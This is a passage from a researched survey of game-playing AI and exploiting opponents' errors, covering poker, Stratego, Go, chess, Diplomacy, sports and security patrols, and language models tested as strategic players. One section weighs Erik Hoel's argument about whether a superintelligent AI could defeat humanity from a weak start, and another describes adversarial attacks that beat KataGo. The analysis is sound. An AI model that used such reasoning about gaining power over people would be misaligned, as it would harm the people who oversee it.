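Local best response lost more than 35 big blinds per hundred hands to DeepStack. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that DeepStack was close to equilibrium, and its true exploitability is unknown. Lisý and Bowling give an example where the method fails. Against a program that considered all its cards but only a few bet sizes, local best response lost 54 big blinds per hundred hands when limited to the same sizes, while an exact best response in that restricted game would have won 9. When they allowed local best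 response many more bet sizes, it won 240.

Near-equilibrium play also misses most of the profit available from weak opponents. Milec and colleagues note that even players who lose heavily to local best response can tie with near-equilibrium programs or lose to them very slowly. Libratus, for instance, won 6.3 big blinds per hundred hands from Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 competition winner. Lisý and Bowling expected Baby Tartanian8 to be highly exploitable, so it was probably possible to win far more.

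### Six players and no guarantee

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold 'em, where an equilibrium strategy offers a player no guarantees. They aimed for a program that consistently beat strong human players instead of one that played an equilibrium. Pluribus started with random play and improved by playing copies of itself for eight days on one server, at a cost of about $144 in rented computing.

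Pluribus used no human data and never adapted to its opponents. According to Brown and Sandholm, existing methods of exploitation needed too many hands to compete with people except in small games. When Pluribus searched ahead during a hand, however, it assumed that beyond a certain point each player might continue with Pluribus's basic strategy or with a version that folded, called or raised more often. This discouraged it from choosing a plan that worked against only one style of play.

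The professionals played under fixed aliases, so they could track how each player behaved and adapt to Pluribus, which could not adapt to them. Pluribus still won both when it played against five professionals and when five copies of it played against one. Its lead over the tables of five professionals was large by poker standards but uncertain. If Pluribus had only been good enough to break even, it would have done at least this well about 3% of the time. Of the two professionals who each faced five copies, one lost by a statistically significant margin, and the other's loss could have been due to chance.

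Theory partly explains Pluribus's success. The program learned by counterfactual regret minimization, which raises the probability of actions that would have done better in earlier practice games. In any finite game, this method drives average regret towards zero and eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative no matter what the opponents do. That removes many mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee a profit against five people who use other strategies.

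The nature of poker probably explains the rest. The rules forbid collusion, and the professionals did not know who else was at the table, so they could not easily combine against the program as Ben and Cal did against Ann. Self-play also led Pluribus to a style that worked alongside human play, even though some of its bets differed from what professionals favored. It gave up "limping" (entering a hand by just matching the big blind), which professionals already considered a mistake from most seats.

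### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold 'em, so methods that consider every hand an opponent might hold do not work in Stratego.

The Stratego program DeepNash reached the top three on the internet platform Gravon in 2022. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion quoted in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected it to do very well if it entered the World Championship. But the best human players remained stronger until *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer,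 a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, winning 15, drawing four and losing one.

The researchers designed the match to let Niemeijer exploit Ataraxos if he could. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him for each win and draw. One of his rivals says that margins between top players are usually very small because everyone has to take risks. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 World Championship.

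Ataraxos learned entirely from self-play, and training cost a few thousand dollars. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle through strategies that each beat the last, like rock, paper and scissors. Sokota and colleagues damped these cycles by limiting how much the program could change its play at each step, allowing large changes early in training and smaller ones later.

During a game, Ataraxos uses a second network to predict what the opponent's hidden pieces are. This network is a kind of opponent model, but it learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself. It therefore predicted Niemeijer's pieces as though he played like Ataraxos, and the program still won by a wide margin.

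The same methods beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side and more bluffing. They also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

Generals.io is an online game in which two armies spread across a grid and each tries to capture the other's base. Players see only the area around their own territory, along with running totals of each side's land and troops. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It played only against the current version of itself and was rewarded only for winning.

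The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier program by two of the same researchers started by imitating expert players and reached only the top 25. The new program ranked first without imitation, but other parts of the design also changed, so the comparison doesn't prove that imitation was a handicap.

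The program receives a record of how the opponent's land and troop totals have changed over the last 512 turns, which helps it infer whether he is expanding or preparing to attack. This lets it respond to his play in the current game without a model of him as a person. Turns last half a second, so some of its advantage may come from never being slow or tired.

Ataraxos and the Generals.io program stayed ahead for weeks against opponents who were free to study them. These results are more convincing than a short match would be because people had time to adapt. Brown and Sandholm (2019) observe that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them after gaining more experience.

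### Chess and Go

Players see the whole position in chess and Go, so perfect play doesn't require randomness. Computing it is still far from feasible, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. An engine looks some number of moves ahead, estimates the value of the positions it reaches assuming both sides play well from there, and chooses the move that does best against strong replies.

Deep Blue, which used 480 custom chips, beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Neither program had solved its game or needed to predict its opponent's particular mistakes. A weak chess move loses ground to good play whether or not anybody expected it.

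Very strong Go engines can still be far from unbeatable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, a freely available engine stronger than any human. The program trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, so it computed an approximate best response to an almost perfect model of its opponent. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

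The adversarial program beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the group. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), some of the same researchers tested defences, including further training against the known attack. Several defences stopped that attack, but newly trained adversaries beat every defence.

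This is the best demonstration that exploitation can overcome a large difference in general skill, though here the superhuman program was the one exploited. The attackers could practise for millions of moves against an opponent that never changed. In Ismail's theorem, the human has a similar advantage because he can read the AI's code. People could use such a method against an AI if they had a copy of it to practise on, but an AI would need a less exact method against people, because nobody can make a copy of a grandmaster for it to play millions of times.

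### Playing from a lost position

A strong chess engine rarely needs its opponent to blunder, so in ordinary games it is sensible to assume that the opponent will reply well. This assumption works poorly when the engine starts without one of its pieces. Every move then loses against perfect play, so the engine has little basis for choosing between them. It tends to pick whichever move keeps its material deficit smallest, which can mean exchanging pieces and reaching a simple endgame that even a moderate player can win.

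Suppose Ann is a knight down and has two possible moves. If she plays the quiet one, she stays a knight down and wins 5% of the time. The other sets a trap. Ben has one good reply, which wins him a pawn, and any other reply loses him the game. An engine that assumes the good reply chooses the quiet move, because it saves the pawn. But if Ben finds the good reply only 70% of the time, Ann wins at least 30% of the time by setting the trap.

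To choose correctly, Ann needs to estimate how often players like Ben make mistakes, but she doesn't need to know anything about Ben himself. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned through self-play, have built versions on this principle. They trained networks for games that begin without a knight, a rook or a queen, and adjusted the search to expect an opponent weaker than the engine. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, which gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

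Earlier engines without this tuning had mixed results when they gave odds. In January 2016, Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½ in a match with small handicaps, such as a missing pawn. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight. By 2025, Leela's knight-odds version had beaten grandmasters in online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The change since 2020 suggests that the tuning helps, but fast casual games are weaker evidence than a formal match, partly because grandmasters make more errors when they are short of time. The engines also differ in general strength, which may explain some of the change.

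### Can a small handicap defeat any intelligence?

Odds chess is directly relevant to Erik Hoel's argument, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, that luck or small asymmetries could let an ordinary person defeat a superintelligent AI. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the AI is a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem. Hoel says he could beat it at chess, despite being out of practice, if it had only its king and pawns. He thinks a 30-second delay at the start of a StarCraft game would probably be enough for great human players to beat it consistently.

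Hoel is surely right that some positions are hopeless for any player, but the asymmetry in the chess example is not small. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, the AI would start 31 points behind. Engines have beaten grandmasters, at least in blitz, after starting without a knight, which is worth about three points. At some handicap between three and 31 points, no amount of skill would be enough. That limit depends on the opponent and on whether the engine plays for the opponent's mistakes or plays as if there will be none.

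The StarCraft example is more plausible, although Hoel reports no test of it. Straka and colleagues describe how early advantages grow in Generals.io, because each captured square helps produce more troops. In such a game, the disadvantage of a late start grows with every minute. In chess, a player who is a knight ahead doesn't receive another knight later, so the stronger side has time to wait for errors.

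Hoel also argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because noise grows and predictions become less precise. Later results count against this as a general rule. Stratego hides far more information than poker, and its top players are closely matched, yet Ataraxos scored 85% against the best of them, counting draws as half a win. Luck did shrink the advantage in six-player poker, where Pluribus needed thousands of hands to show that it was ahead, and a small edge helps much less in a contest that happens only once.

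His main conclusion concerns a game he calls Conquer the World, in which a lone AI starts with almost nothing and must defeat all of humanity. He compares it to a StarCraft game in which one side has a single worker and the other side's bases cover the whole map. No match between a program and an expert resembles this, so none can refute his conclusion. The conclusion depends on humanity acting as one opponent. One commenter on the essay thought people were more likely to hand decisions over to AI systems, in which case the AI would not start with almost nothing. In a contest among many parties, a weak player can also gain strength by finding allies.

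### Diplomacy and the need to play like people

Alliances decide most games of Diplomacy. Seven players control the powers of early twentieth-century Europe, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another player's units, so players can't get far without allies. They negotiate before each turn, except in the "no-press" version, where they can only signal their intentions through their moves.

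In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a program by self-play alone. It became superhuman in a two-player variant, where interests are directly opposed. In the seven-player game, its play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Copies of the program had developed their own conventions about who would support whom, and these failed when the other players behaved more like people. A driver who has computed the wrong equilibrium has the same problem, which Pluribus seems to have avoided in poker.

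Imitating people doesn't solve it either, because an imitator copies their mistakes along with their conventions. The researchers therefore combined the two approaches in human-regularized planning. The program first learns from recorded games how often people choose each action in a given position. It then searches for better actions, but pays a penalty for moving away from human behaviour. The best compromise is to choose each action with probability proportional to

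h × e^(v/c)

where h is how often people choose the action, v is what the action is worth, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people make a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20%, and the bold one is worth a point more. At c = 5, the program plays the bold move 23% of the time, almost as people do. At c = 1 it does so 40% of the time, and at c = 0.25, 93%.

The formula is quantal response with human habits as the starting point instead of random choice. During planning, the program applies it to every player, so it predicts that the others will act roughly as people do but still respond sensibly to what they stand to gain. It uses a weaker penalty for its own departures from human habits, which lets it play better than the people it learned from.

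Bakhtin and colleagues used this method to train Diplodocus for no-press Diplomacy. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating that adjusted for the strength of opponents.

Cicero, which Meta also announced in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It predicted the other players' moves from the position and the conversation, chose a plan by human-regularized search, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 games in an online league, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The result is weaker than Ataraxos's win over Niemeijer because the league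 was not a championship.

Diplodocus and Cicero depended more on a model of human players than any of the poker or Stratego programs did. The model described players in general, and it helped the programs find moves that other players would support as well as mistakes to exploit. A program designed on the assumption that other players would act like copies of itself could have calculated very well and still ended up without an ally.

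## Evidence from sport, markets and security patrols

The Diplomacy programs learned how people play from records of ordinary games. Researchers have searched similar records from professional sport and some markets for errors that an opponent could exploit. The people in these records have practised one game for years, with careers or large sums at stake, and their rivals study them. If they still make exploitable errors, the results from student volunteers are more likely to hold outside the laboratory.

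### Tennis serves

A server in tennis can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver has to guess which. If Ann wins more points by serving to Ben's left, Ben should guard that side more closely until she wins equally often in both directions. Equal win rates are therefore a sign of equilibrium play. A random order of serves is another sign, because Ben could anticipate a pattern.

Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), used ten matches between leading men to test whether servers win equally often in both directions and whether they choose directions in random order. They divided the serves by player and by side of the court into 40 groups. Win rates for the two directions differed significantly in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two. But the order of the serves was not random, because even these players switched direction too often, as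 people in laboratories do when they try to be unpredictable.

The finding about win rates is weaker than it looks because the samples were small. With 80 serves split evenly between the two sides, the win rates have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. An opponent could benefit from a gap half that size, which the test would not count as significant.

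Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) answered this objection in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* with ball-tracking records of nearly 500,000 serves. Men's win rates still matched the equilibrium prediction closely. Women's matched it less well, and the clear departures came when the receiver was a lower-ranked player. The receiver's rank matters because win rates on serves to the two sides are equal only if the receiver guards those sides in the right proportion. Both men and women served in partly predictable sequences, although higher-ranked men were less predictable.

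These studies compared only serves to the left and right. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues added serves aimed at the receiver's body. They also allowed the chance of winning a point to depend on the score and on where the server had recently aimed, since players may serve better when they repeat a motion. For each pair of players, they estimated how well each kind of serve worked and calculated the server's best response to the receiver's current behaviour. The table shows the estimated chance of winning a service game on a hard court.

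| Server and receiver | Current play | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 94% |
| Federer to Nadal | 83% | 89% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 87% | 95% |

In tennis, a small gain on each point adds up over a game. A server who goes from winning 50% of points to 55% goes from winning 50% of games to 62%. Anderson and colleagues think that players choose sensibly given what they believe, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths.

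Gains this large are hard to believe, because the model distinguishes 324 situations, and a strategy that picks the most successful direction in each will sometimes pick one whose estimated success was too high by luck. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by adding random errors to their estimates, and the gains survived. But they centred the errors on the same estimates they had used to choose the strategy, so the check cannot fully remove the bias. Nobody has tried the strategies on court, and the researchers expect receivers would eventually notice and adapt.

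*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) found departures from equilibrium among ten of the best servers of 2010–2015 by looking separately at points on which the server was in danger of losing the game. The players saved their best serves for these points, and so became more predictable when it mattered most. The paper gives an example from the 1980 Wimbledon final. From one side of the court, John McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20% of the time when he was a point from losing the game. By the end of a long tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand side before McEnroe had served. Borg lost the tie-break but won the match. The paper allows that saving a good serve may still be sensible, because receivers may return a serve better once they have seen it often.

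### Penalty kicks

In football (soccer), a penalty kicker and a goalkeeper choose a direction at almost the same moment. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied 459 penalties from the French and Italian leagues. As expected in equilibrium, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers did. Of the 27 kickers who had taken at least five penalties, five had scoring rates that differed significantly between directions at the 10% level, compared with about three expected by chance.

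Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, reported even closer agreement with the theory. He analysed 1,417 penalties, concentrating on players who had been involved in at least 30. Only two of 22 kickers had significantly different scoring rates to the two sides. Successive choices were also independent, unlike those of tennis players, perhaps because it is easier not to react to the last kick when it was several weeks ago.

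These tests are harder because kickers rarely face the same goalkeeper many times. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* used repeated meetings between the same players and found that most behaved consistently with equilibrium. In that study, treating different opponents as identical produced false evidence against equilibrium. Small samples can also hide real errors. If a kicker scores 80% of the time and has taken 15 penalties to each side, his scoring rates for the two sides must differ by almost 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

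### Fastballs and running plays

Levitt later found clearer errors in much larger datasets. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) analysed more than three million Major League Baseball pitches and almost 128,000 National Football League plays.

In Kovash and Levitt's baseball data, about 65% of pitches were fastballs. Batters did better against fastballs than against other pitches, even when the pitcher, the batter and the count of balls and strikes were the same. Pitchers therefore seem to throw too many fastballs. Kovash and Levitt estimate that a team could allow about 15 fewer runs per season, a 2% reduction, by lowering its share of fastballs by ten percentage points.

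In American football, the attacking team chooses between running with the ball and passing it. An average pass was worth about 0.075 points more than an average run. If teams passed 70% of the time instead of 56%, they would score about 0.63 more points per game. Kovash and Levitt call this estimate and the one for fastballs upper bounds, because opponents would probably adjust.

Pitchers and football teams also alternated too much. After a fastball, another fastball was 4.1 percentage points less likely than it should have been. Football teams were about ten percentage points less likely to pass after a pass than after a run, and the difference grew to 14.5 percentage points when the last play had gone badly. Kovash and Levitt estimate that a defence that anticipated this could allow about one point fewer per game, which is worth half a win over a 16-game season.

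That estimate looks about eight times too high on Kovash and Levitt's own assumptions. They suppose that runs and passes both normally gain 4.5 yards, that the gain halves if the defence is certain of the right play and rises by half if it is certain of the wrong one, and that the effect is proportional to the probability the defence gives each play. If 60% of plays after a pass are runs, a defence that knows this allows 4.41 yards per play, but they calculate 4.32. A ten-point difference between plays after a pass and plays after a run also implies a split of about 55–45 rather than 60–40. With both corrections, the saving drops from 0.18 yards per play to about 0.02, or an eighth of a point per game.

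Professionals therefore do make systematic errors, but small ones. Kovash and Levitt estimate that these errors are worth at most two extra wins in total to a baseball team over a 162-game season.

### How deeply firms reason

Firms differ more in skill than top athletes do, especially in new markets. After a 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, new companies had to choose which towns to enter, and a town was less profitable if many others chose it. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao (2011) fitted a version of the cognitive hierarchy model to these choices. They estimated that managers with more experience and better education reasoned more deeply, and these managers tended to enter towns with fewer competitors.

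A manager may also enter a crowded town because she knows something about it that the researchers don't. But Goldfarb and Xiao's ratings predicted which firms would later succeed, even though they were estimated without data on that success. This makes it more likely that the ratings measured skill. The average rating rose after many firms had failed, so competition seems to remove some shallow reasoners. That would leave fewer errors to exploit in an established industry.

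Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues (2019) found that some firms in the Texas electricity market made persistent errors. Each firm submitted a schedule stating how much power it would supply at each price. Large firms bid close to a best response, but several small ones offered too little extra power as the price rose and so missed profitable sales. When the researchers fitted a cognitive hierarchy model, they estimated that larger firms and those with better-educated managers reasoned more deeply.

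Shallow bidding raised costs across the market because expensive power stations ran while cheaper ones stood partly idle. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that a merger could lower production costs by putting a small firm's plants under more sophisticated managers, even though it reduced competition. Shallow bids may not have been entirely a mistake for a small firm, because a skilled trading team costs about the same whether it manages one power station or twenty, and the extra profit may not have covered that expense.

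Film studios have profited from their customers' shallow reasoning by releasing some films without showing them to critics first. Suppose films vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and studios hide every film below 50. If moviegoers work this out, they expect a hidden film to be worth 25 on average, so a studio with a film worth 40 should show it to critics. Then only films below 25 stay hidden, and moviegoers expect those to be worth 12.5 on average. As in the guessing game, this reasoning repeats until only the worst films go unreviewed.

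Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo examined widely released American films from 2000 to 2009. Films that critics could not see in advance earned 20% to 30% more at the domestic box office than their quality would otherwise predict. A cognitive hierarchy model fitted the data better than an equilibrium model, with moviegoers reasoning about as deeply as people in laboratory games. Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, so part of the difference may come from films whose audiences ignore reviews anyway. Still, this is one of the few cases in which firms seem to have made money on a large scale from their customers' limited reasoning. The studios did not need to know anything about individual moviegoers, who found out that a film was worse than they expected only after they had paid.

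### Planning patrols for imperfect attackers

Security planners have built models of human error into their schedules. From 2007, a program called ARMOR helped randomize police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. It assumed that an attacker would observe the patrols and then choose the best target without error. Later systems assumed an attacker who sometimes makes errors, following a quantal response model.

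A small example shows why the change matters. Ann can guard one of two warehouses each night. Ben gains four units by robbing the first when it is unguarded, or one unit by robbing the second when it is unguarded, and Ann loses what he gains. Her equilibrium strategy is to guard the first on 80% of nights. Ben then gains 0.8 on average at either warehouse, so she loses 0.8 whichever he chooses. Now suppose Ben's choices are noisy, with λ = 1. If Ann guards the first warehouse on 93% of nights, he still tries it about a third of the time, and her average loss drops to 0.71. If Ben were perfectly rational, he would always try the second, and this strategy would lose her 0.93 on average.

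Real attackers may also judge risks differently from the planner. Thanh Nguyen and colleagues (2013) therefore replaced the attacker's true expected payoff with a weighted sum of the reward at a target, the penalty for getting caught and the chance of meeting a guard. They estimated the weights from people's choices. Liu and Halpern (2023) recount in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* that later versions gave different poachers different weights and accounted for whether their earlier attempts had succeeded.

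In laboratory games, patrols based on models of attackers' errors usually did better than patrols designed for a perfect attacker. Nguyen and colleagues tested their patrols with 547 people, who played 11,102 games. Their patrols also outperformed a competing method that guarded against errors without modelling them. They still did better than patrols designed for a perfect attacker when security intelligence experts played the attackers, although the experts made fewer errors than the online workers.

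The evidence from the field is much weaker. In 2011 the US Coast Guard began to schedule patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT, a system that uses a quantal response model. Attacks on ports are too rare to show whether one schedule prevents more of them than another.

Debarun Kar and colleagues (2017) found in patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda that groups of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted poaching better than models like quantal response. During a one-month test of the predictions, rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. The result is encouraging for prediction, but the test did not compare the patrols with equilibrium ones. The records also include only the poaching that rangers noticed, so a model trained on them partly reflects where rangers look.

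### A defence that adapts

An adaptive defence can work without a model of the attacker. In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 online volunteers attack a network of five computers for 50 rounds. In each round, the defender turned some computers into honeypots, decoys that catch intruders. Volunteers gained 10 to 20 points for a successful attack, depending on the computer, and lost 5 to 20 for hitting a honeypot. They saw these amounts but not where the honeypots were, and earned a bonus of up to $3.25 for doing well.

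About a hundred people faced each of three defences. The first always used the same honeypots, and the second chose among four combinations with fixed probabilities from an equilibrium calculation. The third was adaptive: it favoured honeypots that had been profitable so far, with a bonus for those it had rarely tried.

| Defence | People's average score | Expected score with the best choices |
|---|---|---|
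| Same honeypots every round | 612 | 750 |
| Equilibrium calculation | 248 | 447 |
| Adaptive | 173 | Not stated |

People had most trouble with the adaptive defence, although its advantage over the second defence appeared only after at least 20 rounds. The adaptive defence did not model an opponent and used no randomness, so an attacker who knew the algorithm and could see its past choices could have predicted its next one. In another version of the paper, Gutierrez and colleagues say they do not claim it is a perfect adversary for people.

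The equilibrium defence in the experiment was weaker than it needed to be, which may explain some of the advantage that adapting to people seems to have over equilibrium play. Under the defence's probabilities, attacking the fourth computer was worth 8.9 points on average, while attacking the next best target was worth 5.5. In an equilibrium, the defender would not leave one target so much more attractive than the others. The probabilities make four of the computers equally attractive if one ignores the attacker's costs, so the researchers appear to have solved a slightly different game. The table compares their defence with another random defence within the same budget.

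| Honeypots | Probability in the experiment | Alternative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Computers 1, 3 and 4 | 30.3% | 46.8% |
| Computers 2 and 5 | 55.7% | 38.5% |
| Computers 2 and 3 | 9.5% | 0% |
| Computers 3 and 5 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Computers 4 and 5 | 0% | 9.4% |
| Computers 2 and 4 | 0% | 4.0% |
| Attacker's best average per round | 8.9 points | 3.0 points |

A correctly calculated random defence would hold any attacker, however skilled, to an average of 150 points over 50 rounds. People scored 173 points against the adaptive defence, so the experiment does not show that adapting works better than correct randomisation. It is good evidence that people struggle to learn against a defence that keeps changing.

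### Errors that protect the person who makes them

Liu and Halpern argue that some human errors are a reasonable way to cope with limited memory. In their game, a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites. Both know how likely a rhino is to be at each site. The poacher gains a point for catching a rhino and loses one if the ranger catches him.

People tend to visit sites in proportion to the chance of finding a rhino, a habit called probability matching. Suppose the chance is 60% at one site and 30% at another. A poacher with this habit goes to the first site two thirds of the time. In equilibrium he would go there only 45% of the time, because the ranger guards it more. If the ranger noticed the habit and always guarded the first site, the poacher's average loss would rise from 0.28 to 0.57 points per round.

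Liu and Halpern modelled both players as finite automata that make some choices at random. Automata with plenty of memory learned to play the equilibrium, while those with little memory matched probabilities and avoided sites where something bad had happened. The researchers then paid 94 people to play 100 rounds as poachers against a program. After excluding players who seemed to choose without thinking, they found that an automaton with a memory of 2 best reproduced the play of people who matched probabilities, and one with a memory of 10 best reproduced that of a more sophisticated group.

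In simulations against rangers who adapted, poachers with limited memory often did better than those with more, and they did better still when they gave extra weight to getting caught. One ranger used fictitious play, responding to the poacher's average behaviour. Such a ranger can easily find a poacher with a long memory, who tends to stay at the same site, while one with a short memory keeps moving. Because the same habit can hurt a person against one opponent and protect them against another, an exploiter who knows only that people depart from equilibrium cannot tell whether a habit will be a weakness.

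### Payoffs and errors that researchers cannot see

Field researchers see what people chose but have to infer what they wanted. A tennis player with a sore shoulder may avoid a serve that looks best in the records. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such lasting private information, although they argue that their strategies would still win more on average. Kovash and Levitt considered whether fastballs have hidden benefits, such as less strain on a pitcher's arm, and judged them too small to explain the difference. Inferring motives is harder with firms, because researchers also have to estimate costs and demand. If they miss a good reason for a decision, a cognitive hierarchy model may wrongly classify the decision as shallow reasoning.

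An error can also survive because rivals have too little data to notice it. A defence needs about 400 of a football team's plays, or roughly seven games, to detect a ten-percentage-point tendency to alternate play types. It could detect the habit much sooner from league-wide records, if the team behaves like the rest of the league. A program with those records would have an advantage over a coach who relies on watching opponents, but the gain from exploiting this habit is small.

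Rivals can see some other errors but cannot profit from them. When an inexperienced telephone company entered a town that already had many competitors, it reduced the profits of every company there. A cleverer rival that predicted the mistake could avoid the town, but could not gain what the newcomer lost.

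## Tests of language models as players and as predictors of people

Nearly all the programs described so far were designed or trained for one game or one kind of task. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text and can attempt any game described to it in words. That text contains a lot about how people behave, so the model might be able to predict people's mistakes in a game it has never practised.

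Most of these experiments used models released between 2022 and early 2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. A failure by one of the older models is therefore weak evidence about what current systems can do.

### Measuring a model's level

A single choice doesn't reveal how deeply a player reasoned. Suppose a level-0 player chooses A or B at random, a level-1 player always chooses A and a level-2 player always chooses B. A language model that chooses A 70% of the time could be at level 0 in 60% of rounds and level 1 in the rest, for an average level of 0.4. It could also be at level 1 in 70% of rounds and level 2 in the rest, for an average of 1.3. Researchers therefore need data from several games, or an assumption about how levels are distributed.

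In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 14,400 choices from six language models in 15 two-player games. They then looked for the mixture of levels that made those choices most probable, using first a level-k model and then the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each level responds to a mixture of all lower ones. The table shows the language models' average levels.

| Model | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | Cognitive hierarchy, with a record of earlier rounds |
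|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.23 |

Wright and Leyton-Brown used the cognitive hierarchy model to estimate people's average level of reasoning at between 0.70 and 0.76. Some of the language models' levels are higher and others lower, although the models played different games from the people. The models' ranking also depends on the method, since Llama comes first in one column and third in the next.

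The models could probably have done better if they had been able to work through the game in writing, as newer reasoning models do before they answer. They were instructed to reply with only a single number. When each model could first consult another copy of itself as an adviser, the level-k estimates fell for five of the six. The CHBench paper suggests that cooperative models may accept an adviser's suggestions too readily.

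The paper also reports that a model's level of reasoning hardly changed from one opponent to another. This is unsurprising for models without a record of earlier rounds, because they had no information about their opponent. But levels stayed fairly stable even with a record. An exploiter has to adjust its level to its opponent, because the best response to one opponent may be a mistake against another.

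### Do they revise their beliefs?

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models play at a level that depends on the type of game and then stays fixed. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters.

One test used a public goods game with ten rounds. In each round, four players get 20 tokens each and can put any number of them into a common pot. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group gains overall. People start by contributing about half their tokens, and in the data Teo used for comparison, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The language models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

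This is weaker evidence than it looks. People contribute less over time partly because they see others contributing little. Each language model played with copies of itself, so if all four contributed steadily, none received evidence that the others would contribute less. When Teo told the largest model the others' average contribution, it changed its own contribution about as much as people do.

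The last round is a better test, because a player who cares only about tokens has no reason to contribute when no later rounds remain. Even when the instructions identified the last round, the largest model contributed its usual amount in nearly every version of the test. This result probably doesn't hold for newer models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which frontier models stopped cooperating in the last round of a finite game.

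In the two-thirds guessing game, the largest Qwen model almost always guessed 44.4. It seems to have answered with an intermediate step of the textbook argument for guessing 0.

### A habit that beats one opponent and loses to another

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave six models a version of rock-paper-scissors that people had played in an earlier experiment. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each played three matches of 50 rounds against each of two simple programs, which followed a fixed rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss and chose at random after a draw. The table shows the players' average number of rounds won minus rounds lost.

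| Program's rule | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a winning move; after a loss, play what beats its own last move | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| After a win, play what its last move beats; repeat a losing move | +6.4 | −6.4 |

A player who knew either rule could have finished a 50-round match about 30 ahead, so even the models' better result was poor. That result also seems to have come from a habit that happened to suit the opponent. After a loss, the models tended to play whatever their last move would have beaten. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper would usually play scissors next, which wins if the program repeats paper.

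The same habit loses repeatedly against a program that follows a winning paper with rock. The model plays scissors and loses to the rock. It then plays paper, the program switches to scissors, and the model loses again. People adapted better than the models, which hardly changed their play. This program usually repeats a losing move, so a player who has just won can win again with the same move. People repeated their winning moves over 20 percentage points more often against it than against the other program.

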